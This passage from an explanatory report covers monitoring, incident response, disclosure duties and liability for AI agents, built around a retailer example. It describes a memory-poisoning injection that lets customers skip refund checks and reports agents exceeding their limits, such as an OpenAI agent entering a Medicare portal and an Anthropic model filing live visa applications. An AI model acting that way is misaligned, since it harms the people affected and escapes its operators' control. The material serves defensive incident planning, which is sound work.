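| Zhang and colleagues | Rules choose which actions the model reviews; whole runs | 72.8% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic | Two rounds of model review; single actions by a coding agent | 83% | 0.4% |
| *AgentTrust*, June | Rules alone; single actions | 93.9% | 2.1% |
| *AgentTrust*, June | Rules, with a model stepping in only when confident; single actions | 99.1% | 2.1% |

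The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different attacks and counted different things, but the comparisons within each study favour combining methods. An earlier paper also called *AgentTrust* (2026), published in May, had a model review every action that the rules had not blocked. Misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3% on its independent test, but false alarms rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. The June paper avoided that increase by letting the model override the rules only when its confidence was high. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of medical agents. Rules caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of models caught 87% and the two together caught 97%.

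Zhang and colleagues combined the methods to save money. Using rules to select actions for review cut the model's token use by 69%, but it also led to fewer detections. Better records would have helped in two of the missed runs, where the log identified a browser click only by a number, which was not enough for the rules to identify the button the agent had pressed.

In 14 of the 59 runs that the combined system caught, the reviewing model refused to process the record, apparently because its contents were harmful. Zhang and colleagues blocked the agent in those cases and counted them as detections. Without those 14 detections, the catch rate could have been as low as 55.6%. A retailer using such a model would have to decide what happens to a customer's refund when the model refuses to process a record.

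Anthropic's 83% comes from only 52 real cases, and an outside test of the same product had very different results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the tool let through 81% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 19.8% of harmless ones. The test varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage the action could do. More than a third of the actions never reached the reviewing model, and it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones that did. BestHub's article is a second-hand summary, so some caution about its figures is warranted. Still, the gap is large enough that deployers should test a reviewer on their own agent's work before relying on it.

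### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a large retailer's agent has a million conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

- Harmful conversations flagged: 10 × 90% = 9
- Harmless conversations flagged: 999,990 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000
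- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Reading every alert at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, or the full working day of 10 or 11 employees. Only about one alert in 112 would be a real case, and people who see so few may well stop looking carefully. The assumed false-alarm rate is also optimistic. At the 5.9% that Zhang and colleagues measured, there would be 59,000 false alarms a day. About half of their test set was harmful, so the problem hardly shows in their results.

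Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last harmful conversation. Catching every harmful conversation would add only one detection a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 alerts. At Anthropic, a second round of review cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. With the same proportional changes, the retailer's 1,000 false alarms would fall to about 47 and its nine detections to eight.

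OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents seems to have produced a manageable number of alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of sessions over five months, many of them triggered by deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence about harm that both the employees and the monitor missed.

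#### Ranking alerts by possible loss

The retailer can skip alerts about small losses, because reviewing them costs more than it saves. If an employee costs $30 an hour, a five-minute review costs $2.50. When 0.9% of alerts are real, reviewing one about a $34 refund saves about 30 cents on average, even if the review always prevents the loss. Reviewing one about a changed email address, which could lead to $2,000 of fraud, saves about $18. A review breaks even when the possible loss is about $280.

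This calculation assumes that every alert is equally likely to be real, so the retailer should adjust it after learning which kinds of alert usually are real. The retailer should add up the possible loss for each customer or card, because many small refunds to one person, say 50, can together be a significant loss. It should also count harm to customers, because a leaked address may put somebody in danger even if it costs the retailer nothing.

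#### Blocking only risky actions

An organisation could instead run the detector only on conversations in which the agent attempts a risky action, such as a large refund or a change of contact details. If 20,000 of the million conversations include such an action, and eight of the 10 harmful conversations are among them, the same detector would catch about seven of the eight and raise about 20 false alarms. Roughly a quarter of the alerts would be real, and one employee could review all the alerts in a little over two hours.

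With so few alerts, the retailer can hold each flagged action until an employee has checked it, which delays about 20 genuine customers a day instead of 1,000. This works only if the detector runs before the action. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to do so, but Zavrak's examines a session only after it ends. The two harmful conversations outside the risky group would go unnoticed, so the retailer still needs to limit what the agent can read.

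All of these calculations require the retailer to know its detector's catch rate, which it cannot learn by reading random conversations. If the detector misses one harmful conversation a day, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has about a 0.1% chance of including it. The retailer will learn more by sending harmful requests from test accounts and counting how many the detector flags. It can then compare later complaints and disputed payments with the alerts to see which kinds of harm its tests left out.

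## How should an organisation respond when its agent causes harm?

Suppose the retailer's agent keeps notes between conversations, so returning customers don't have to explain a problem twice. It normally asks for a photograph before refunding damaged goods, but a customer has persuaded it to save a note that anyone who mentions the "July batch" can skip this step. Other people start using the phrase. On Saturday afternoon the agent reaches its hourly refund cap, and the employee who gets the alert finds 19 refunds without photographs.

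### What counts as an incident?

OpenAI defines an agent incident as any failure or misuse that has an unauthorised effect, or plausibly could have had one. The 19 refunds and the deletion at PocketOS both qualify, even though the deletion involved no attacker.

Older definitions of an incident fit intrusions better than harm caused by an organisation's own agent. NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses a definition from US federal law. It covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and violations of law or security policy. That probably includes an agent deleting a database, but it may not include an agent misreading the returns policy and turning away 200 customers, although those customers have lost money.

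*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposes treating attacks on AI separately from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. NIST plans guidance on both. Its work on misuse and malfunction will concentrate on national security and public safety, so it will probably be of little help to the retailer with wrongly refused refunds.

Responders also need to know whether the agent completed a harmful action or only attempted it. If injected text makes the agent try to email order records to a stranger and the network blocks the message, that attempt discloses nothing. It may still be an incident, because the same text could work by another route. OpenAI bases severity on what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments are exposed. By that standard, the refunds are more urgent than the blocked email, but responders should still find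 out where the email instruction came from.

### Stopping the task and revoking its authority

The employee first stops the conversations that are producing refunds, so the harness sends nothing more to the model and the model makes no new tool calls. The employee then revokes the agent's tokens before they expire. OpenAI treats these as separate operations, and the harm can continue if a responder does only one of them.

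Stopping a task does not cancel its tokens. Suppose the support agent passed a complaint to the returns agent at 14:04, with a token valid for five minutes. If the employee ends the support conversation at 14:05, the returns agent can still issue a refund at 14:08. A thief with a copy of an ordinary bearer token could use it from another computer, even if no agent is running.

Revoking a token, however, may not halt work that has already begun. If the payments service checked the token only once, when it accepted a batch of 50 refunds at 14:04, it may still pay all 50. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the authorisation server has revoked it, so they will accept a revoked token until it expires unless the retailer notifies them. An agent that is still running when its token fails may look for another way to finish the task.

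The retailer can deal with all of this in a fixed order:

1. Tell the authorisation server to issue no new tokens to the agent.
2. Stop the affected conversations, and any other agents they have called.
3. Revoke the existing tokens and notify every service that accepts them.
4. Cancel refunds that are waiting in a queue.
5. Try an old token at each service to confirm that it no longer works.

Someone must have the authority to shut the agent down, even at the weekend. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the incident policy state which roles may shut systems down. The retailer should let the employee on call switch off refunds without asking anyone, because a mistaken shutdown only delays some refunds. Switching off the whole agent might need a manager's agreement, provided the manager can be reached at once. OpenAI would also allow automated responses, but only for narrowly limited containment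 steps that the organisation has approved in advance.

### Containing the harm without closing everything

OpenAI advises removing the narrowest risky capability. The retailer would therefore set its payments service to block all refunds requested by agents, but still let customers look up orders through the support agent. If the retailer only removed the refund tool from the support agent, the returns agent could still issue refunds.

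A partial shutdown is safe only if the responders understand what went wrong. They can keep order lookup running if the problem is a note about photographs, but not if the agent has shown one customer another's address, because lookup would then be the dangerous function. When responders can't tell which functions are affected, they should switch off the whole agent, as Meta did with its account recovery tool.

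The refund requests will keep arriving, so the retailer needs staff to take over. If 20 customers an hour ask for refunds and each request takes six minutes, the work will fully occupy two employees. They need their own logins because the retailer has revoked the agent's credentials. They also need to apply the same checks as the agent, since the people quoting the "July batch" may quote it to staff too.

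Meanwhile, responders have to check other systems for the same problem. The returns agent may read the same notes, and a second website may run a copy of the same agent. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on systems nobody is watching. They also discuss letting an attacker continue inside a monitored environment to gather evidence, but say that the delay can be dangerous and that responders should consult the legal department first. That risk seems hard for a retailer to justify over $34 refunds.

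### Preserving evidence that may not exist tomorrow

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, recommends making forensic copies before containment. Following this literally could be expensive if the agent keeps paying refunds while somebody copies files. The retailer can instead copy first only when a containment step would destroy evidence. Refusing refunds at the payments service destroys no evidence, so it should happen immediately. Erasing the agent's notes would destroy the best evidence of how the attack worked, so the employee should copy them first.

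This evidence is especially important for agents because investigators may not be able to reproduce the failure. In ordinary software, as Microsoft explains, responders can repeat the input, find the defect and show that a fix works. A language model may respond differently when given the same prompt again. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends keeping the model's raw output as well as the system prompt, the user's messages and the settings. The audit record for each refund then links that output to the payment.

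The vendor may also have changed the model since the incident, in which case the investigation will test a different system from the one that issued the refunds. The retailer should record the exact version, including any fallback model that answered, and ask the vendor how long the old version will remain available.

Stored memory can keep an attack going after a restart. Ending every conversation would leave the "July batch" note in place, and the next conversation would load it. Deleting that note may not be enough, because the agent may have written others based on it, such as "this customer doesn't need to send photographs". The retailer has to check the notes written since the first contaminated one, or restore a copy of the memory from before it. Restoring is quicker but loses any legitimate notes written since then.

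If a vendor runs the platform, it may hold some of the evidence, including the harness logs and the records of which model answered. OpenAI advises deployers to understand what evidence their provider can supply, and Nelson and colleagues want the contract to define each side's duties, the flow of information and who has authority to act. Before an incident, the retailer should find out how quickly it can get the logs and whether the vendor has someone who can revoke a credential outside working hours.

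Responders should also record their own actions. A note that somebody revoked the tokens at 14:12 helps an investigator interpret the failed requests that follow. Nelson and colleagues accept that not every incident may need formal chain-of-custody procedures, which document everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. The retailer should consider them if it might sue or expects a prosecution.

### Repairing, testing and restarting

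Repair includes customers' records and money as well as the software. Some of the 19 people may really have received broken goods, so the retailer should review each refund before demanding any money back. If the agent had changed email addresses, the retailer would restore the old ones and cancel any password resets sent to the new ones. It cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's address, but it can warn the customer, and the law may require it to.

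The Coalition for Secure AI lists updates to the system prompt among its remedies. An instruction to ignore notes about photographs would help, but only if the model follows it. A stronger fix would be for the payments service to require an uploaded photograph for any refund the agent labels as damage. The retailer should also stop one customer's conversation from writing notes that affect other customers.

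Testing whether the attack still works takes more than one attempt. If the attack works 5% of the time, a single replay has a 95% chance of failing even if the retailer has fixed nothing. To be 95% confident that the attack now works less than 1% of the time, the retailer needs 299 replays without a success, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. This assumes that the replays are independent, and it covers only that wording of the attack. The photograph rule is ordinary software, so a few requests with and without a photograph will show whether it works.

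The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and set criteria for each phase. The retailer could first allow refunds up to $20 and have an employee review each one, then return to the $100 limit after a week without problems. OpenAI recommends writing down in advance what is required to resume service, which should make it harder for a manager under pressure from angry customers to restart too early.

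### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a customer-chat product that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to clients' other systems, including their customer records in Salesforce. Attackers stole those tokens and used them to read the clients' data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce referred at the time to "a small number of customers", which may be fair as a share of its client base but gives a poor idea of the scale.

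The attackers used stolen tokens that worked without the chatbot, so they did not need to manipulate it or rely on a model's error. The case is relevant because many organisations had to revoke an agent product's access at once, and most of them did not control the tokens.

The timeline below draws on Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and on the notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* and in Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025). It also uses the accounts of two clients, Cloudflare (2025) and Workday.

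| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An attacker gets into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it keeps code, and later takes clients' tokens from Drift's cloud systems |
| 8–18 August | The attacker uses the tokens to export data from clients' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The attacker also reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift |
| 17 August | The attacker exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
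| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all tokens linking Drift to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare; Workday learns of the problem, disconnects Drift and invalidates its tokens |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account, revokes its credentials and removes all Salesloft software |
| 26 August | Google publishes its findings |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised; Salesforce disables Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC and all other Salesloft connections later that day |
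| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores Salesloft's other connections but not Drift's |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online, with some connections still off |

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Salesforce tokens for every client at once on 20 August. Google had revoked the tokens for its own email service by 28 August. Clients could also disconnect Drift themselves, as Workday and Cloudflare did, but only after they knew there was a reason to. Some clients had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which Salesloft could not cancel centrally, so those clients had to revoke each key at the service that had issued it.

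The first notice gave clients little reason to hurry. It asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce and said that clients without that connection were unaffected. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that it did not mention stolen tokens. The attacker had already used Drift's tokens to read email on 9 August, but Google did not issue its wider warning until eight days after the first notice. A client that relied on the first notice could have left its other tokens active until then.

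Elastic, a software company, investigated even though it had received no notice that it was affected. It found that its Salesforce data was safe but that one email account had been exposed through Drift. A deployer that hears of a breach at a vendor should also investigate without waiting for notice, because the vendor may not yet know the full extent of the breach.

Taking the chatbot offline in August would not have stopped anyone who already had a token. Revoking the tokens blocked that access, but only three days after the final export of Cloudflare's data. The stolen support cases also contained other credentials that customers had pasted in. Cloudflare searched the text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, with no sign that anyone had misused them. Responders therefore have to revoke the credentials inside stolen data as well as the one used to steal it.

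The attacker deleted the export job from Cloudflare's Salesforce account, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. CyberScoop reported in September, however, that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account. A later summary by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. The end date may only mark the day Drift went offline, or the attacker may have kept some access to Drift's systems after the revocation on 20 August.

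### NIST's guide and the Coalition's framework

NIST's guide replaced a 2012 version that gave detailed instructions for handling incidents. Nelson and colleagues write that such details now change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one document to cover them. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework supplies some of that detail for AI systems. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced the framework in November 2025, seven months after NIST's guide came out.

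| | NIST SP 800-61 revision 3 | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cybersecurity incidents in general | AI incidents, including agents that act unexpectedly |
| Structure | Six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover | Five phases, from preparation to post-incident review, with sample playbooks and a table that maps NIST's functions to AI-specific steps |
| Containment | General criteria, and who may act | Steps for each type of system, such as disabling an agent's tools or resetting its memory |
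| Outside providers | A contract sets out duties and authority to act | Providers secure the model and its infrastructure; users manage prompts, application filters and detection |
| Lessons | Share them as soon as they are found | Hold a review within one to two weeks of resolution |

The retailer can use the two together, with NIST's guide to assign authority and the Coalition's framework as a technical checklist. Some steps in the checklist, such as copying a model's weights or retraining it, are for model developers, and a retailer that rents its model cannot do them. Other steps are weak on their own. For example, an emergency prompt filter is as vulnerable to persistent attackers as any other filter. NIST's advice on lessons seems better for an agent, because a second deployment with the same fault could do a lot of harm in two weeks.

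### A drill for the retailer

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with technical drills that measure response times. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used two discussion exercises to refine its playbook for AI incidents. OpenAI recommends drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one with a compromised capability and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The retailer can combine these two drills in a test copy of its systems, with invented customers and the same login and payment software as the live systems.

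1. **14:00.** The organisers plant the "July batch" note, and test customers start claiming refunds. A second planted instruction tells the agent to email order records to an outside address, which the network blocks.
2. **14:10.** The employee on call receives the alert and has to establish which action succeeded and which failed.
3. **14:15.** Agents' refunds should be off at the payments service. The employee decides whether order lookup can stay on and writes down why.
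4. **14:20.** The employee has copied the agent's notes, stopped its conversations and revoked its tokens. The organisers, who kept a long-lived test token from before the drill, now try it at every service.
5. **14:30.** Two employees take over refunds for an hour. The organisers include one impostor among the genuine customers.
6. **15:30.** Somebody asks the vendor for its logs and records how long they take to arrive.
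7. **Monday.** The team lists every affected order from the records alone, repairs the fault, repeats the attack 299 times and decides whether to restart.

The organisers should measure how much money the agent paid out after the alert, how many affected orders the team missed, and how long customers waited for staff. If the old token can still be used to open an order at 14:20, the retailer should fix revocation before the real agent resumes issuing refunds. It should then repeat the drill with a different fault, preferably one with no attacker, such as a wrong date in the refund policy.

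## Who must be told of an incident, and how soon?

If a customer asks the retailer's agent about a late parcel and the agent replies with another customer's name, home address and order history, the retailer may have to report the mistake. Nobody broke in and the customer didn't ask for the record, but whether breach laws apply depends mainly on what happened to the data.

### Is it a breach if nobody broke in?

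Article 4 of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, even by accident, to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The retailer could argue that a wrong answer is not a breach of security, but keeping one customer's records from another is part of the security that the GDPR requires. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, also counts misdirected post as a breach. In one example from its 2021 guidelines, a shop mixed up two packing slips and sent two customers each other's shoes and personal details.

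The EDPB did not think the shop had to notify anyone formally, because the risk was low. Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data must notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the affected people too if the risk to them is high. If the agent sends a shoe buyer's address to a stranger, the retailer may only need to record the breach internally. If the recipient is a former partner the buyer has moved to escape, the retailer should notify the authority and warn the buyer at once.

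The same definition covers an agent that deletes customer records or saves the wrong email address. It does not cover the 19 refunds without photographs, because the agent did not lose, change or disclose any personal data.

Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code defines a breach more narrowly, as an "unauthorized acquisition" of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. This does not require a break-in either, although the retailer might argue that a customer does not "acquire" a record that the agent sends unasked. The bigger difference is that the statute counts only specific combinations as personal information, such as a name with a social security number or medical information, or an email address with its password. A name with a home address and a list of purchases is not among them, so the retailer would probably not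 have to notify anyone in California. That could change if the order history included medical information, such as a note that the customer had returned a mattress because of a spinal condition.

### The main duties

| Rule | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | Applies since May 2018 |
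| GDPR, Article 34 | Breach likely to cause a high risk to people | The same organisation tells those people | Without undue delay | Applies since May 2018 |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Significant incident in a covered sector | The affected organisation tells the national cyber response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Works through national laws, due by October 2024 |
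| DORA, Article 19 | Major IT incident at a financial firm | The firm tells its financial regulator | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Applies since January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Actively exploited flaw, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer tells the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
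| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider tells the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | Depends on the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US securities rule, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incident | Listed company tells investors in a public filing | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Applies since December 2023 |
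| California breach law | Breach involving the listed kinds of data | Business tells affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days after discovery; attorney general within 15 days of telling residents | These deadlines apply since January 2026 |
| Other state breach laws | Varies; usually involves listed kinds of data | Business tells residents and often a state official | Often 30 to 60 days, or no fixed number | In force in every state |

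Most of these rules would not apply to the retailer. NIS2 covers larger online marketplaces, where other businesses sell, but not ordinary online shops. DORA covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software products, who could include the agent's vendor. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority, but only if the system is high-risk.

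Accidentally exposing customer data can count as a cybersecurity incident under the US securities rule, even without malicious activity, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained when it adopted the rule in 2023. One misdirected order would not be material to investors, but an agent mixing up records for months might be.

Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting Article 33 to high-risk breaches and extending its deadline to 96 hours. A retailer that plans for 72 hours would meet either deadline. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to withdraw its rule, so a listed company should check the current text whenever it updates its response plan.

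### When the clock starts

The GDPR's 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, which may be long after it happened. The EDPB considers an organisation aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The organisation can investigate briefly to reach that certainty, but it cannot delay the deadline by not investigating. The SEC's four days start later, when the company decides that the incident is material, though it must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

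It is harder to say when an organisation became aware of an incident if the first report went to an agent. Suppose the customer who received the wrong record writes in the chat at 18:00 on Friday, "This isn't my order." The agent apologises and closes the conversation, and an employee reads it at 09:00 on Monday. If the retailer became aware when the employee read the message, it has until 09:00 on Thursday. If it became aware when the agent received the message, the deadline is 18:00 on Monday, nine hours after the employee read it. The EDPB's guidance does not settle which time counts. The retailer can avoid the question by having ordinary software send any message about somebody else's data straight to the employee on call.

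The retailer does not need to finish its investigation before it notifies the authority, because Article 33 lets it send what it knows and add the rest in stages. In an early notice, the retailer might say only when the breach happened, what kind of data it involved and that the agent's order lookup is now off.

### When the vendor finds out first

A vendor that runs the agent may discover the breach before the retailer does. If the vendor handles customers' data on the retailer's behalf, it is a processor under the GDPR and must tell the retailer without undue delay. The EDPB treats the retailer as aware once the vendor has told it, so the retailer's 72 hours normally start then. Any delay by the vendor still leaves customers exposed for longer.

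Delays can also add up when notice passes through several companies. If the model developer has 24 hours to tell the vendor and the vendor has another 24 hours to tell the retailer, two days can pass before the retailer hears anything. The retailer's contract with the vendor should set a time limit and require the vendor to report suspected breaches as well as confirmed ones. California requires a company that holds data for another business to inform that business immediately after discovering a breach.

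If the retailer's own logs show the agent opening hundreds of orders for one visitor, the retailer may already be aware of a breach, even if the vendor hasn't confirmed one. For listed companies, the SEC's definition of information systems covers those the company uses as well as those it owns, so a breach at a vendor can require a filing.

### The Medicare portal

These duties mostly fall on the organisation whose systems or data were harmed, but in Australia in 2026, the organisation that knew about the incident was the one whose agent had caused it.

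Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that an internal OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia in the early hours of 19 June. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian body. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

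OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there found the message the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

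For about 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI therefore apparently did not know about the breach. For the other 29, it did. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of awareness would have brought the email forward by about 26 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54. The 29 days still mattered because the flaw remained in the portal and somebody else could have found it.

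OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. The review also criticised the government because its procedures were designed for malicious attacks and it was slow to recognise what was new about this incident.

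The review recommends that Australia "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. On 10 November the government announced plans that go further, and it intends to legislate in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose significant penalties on AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The duty would fall on companies that develop and operate the most advanced ("frontier") models, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. A shop that only rents a model would probably not be covered.

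### The White House warning

The US government reacted to a similar problem in October. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but looked for the real one when the practice form failed to load. In July, another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. As with Medicare, most of the delay came before the company knew.

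On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, responded with a public statement telling AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. They called this process "not optional" and warned that the task force would not tolerate delayed notification. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement in full.

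The warning seems to have little legal force of its own. It cited no statute requiring such reports, and Curi and colleagues noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. It referred to an agreement that leading AI companies had signed with Trump in September, which he has called "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, had yet to build the system for receiving reports. Companies still have practical reasons to comply, because another of the leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

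By November, task force officials had also recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose more, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). This is in tension with the administration's earlier position. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company reason to be careful, but it can also discourage the company from disclosing incidents.

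The warning does not appear to bind ordinary deployers. But "incidents involving their models" could include a failure of the retailer's agent, so developers may start asking their business customers for details of these failures.

### Should there be a dedicated duty?

Existing AI reporting laws, including the three state laws that Fischer and Presta describe, are aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53 gives these developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will normally require a report within 72 hours when they take effect at the start of 2027. All three define a critical incident so narrowly that no known case of an agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly qualified.

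The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still disputed whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion, because it killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and may not have caused serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

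The Medicare case is a good argument for a dedicated reporting duty. If OpenAI is right that its agent reached no personal information, a law about personal data would not have required a report, even though the agent broke into a government system. The victim also could not be expected to recognise the intruder as an OpenAI agent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. It also recommends that developers report near misses and incidents during training and internal use, and that governments require independent investigations of the serious ones.

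Collected reports could also show which failures recur. Hoefer expects them to help insurers judge which controls reduce risk and courts judge which failures were foreseeable. A retailer that finds the "July batch" note can fix its own agent, but other shops on the same platform may have the same fault and no way of knowing.

However, a candid report can be used against the company that writes it. It may state which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would need to prove. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early. A broad safe harbour could leave injured customers without evidence, but a narrower one could keep the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to anyone who sues.

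Reports also take time to write and read. One incident at a bank could already require notices under both the GDPR and DORA, each with its own form and deadline. Requiring notice of near misses would add many more reports. If 10,000 deployers each reported one blocked injection a week, an authority would receive 520,000 reports a year, most of them about attacks that the controls had stopped.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In October, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary guidance on training and evaluating advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance uses the term "control incident" only for cases where an agent, without being told to, does something significant that breaches its operator's limits or weakens human oversight. The term excludes incidents caused primarily by prompt injection, because an adversary directed the agent. This distinction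 is useful to a developer that wants to know whether its model misbehaves unprompted, but it would be a poor legal test for deployers because it would leave out ForcedLeak and similar attacks.

The case for a dedicated duty is therefore strongest for model developers and for vendors whose platforms run agents for many clients. These companies can see patterns across deployments, and outsiders often cannot learn of an incident unless the companies disclose it. A narrower duty seems more sensible for ordinary deployers. It would cover completed harm to outsiders and failures of a control that other organisations also use. The retailer can get part of the benefit without a new law if it tells its vendor about the "July batch" note and its contract requires the vendor to pass on similar warnings from other clients.

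## When is an organisation answerable for what its agent says or agrees to?

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent how long they have to return a blender, and the agent answers "60 days" when the real limit is 30. The payments service cannot catch the mistake, because the agent has only sent a message. If the customer buys the blender and brings it back after 45 days, they could make two separate claims, which have different defences. One is that the false answer caused them a loss, and the other is that the retailer promised them 60 days and must keep its promise.

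### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the discount six days after the conversation, but Air Canada refused to pay.

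Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The wording is the tribunal's, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

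Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. The tribunal found that it did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
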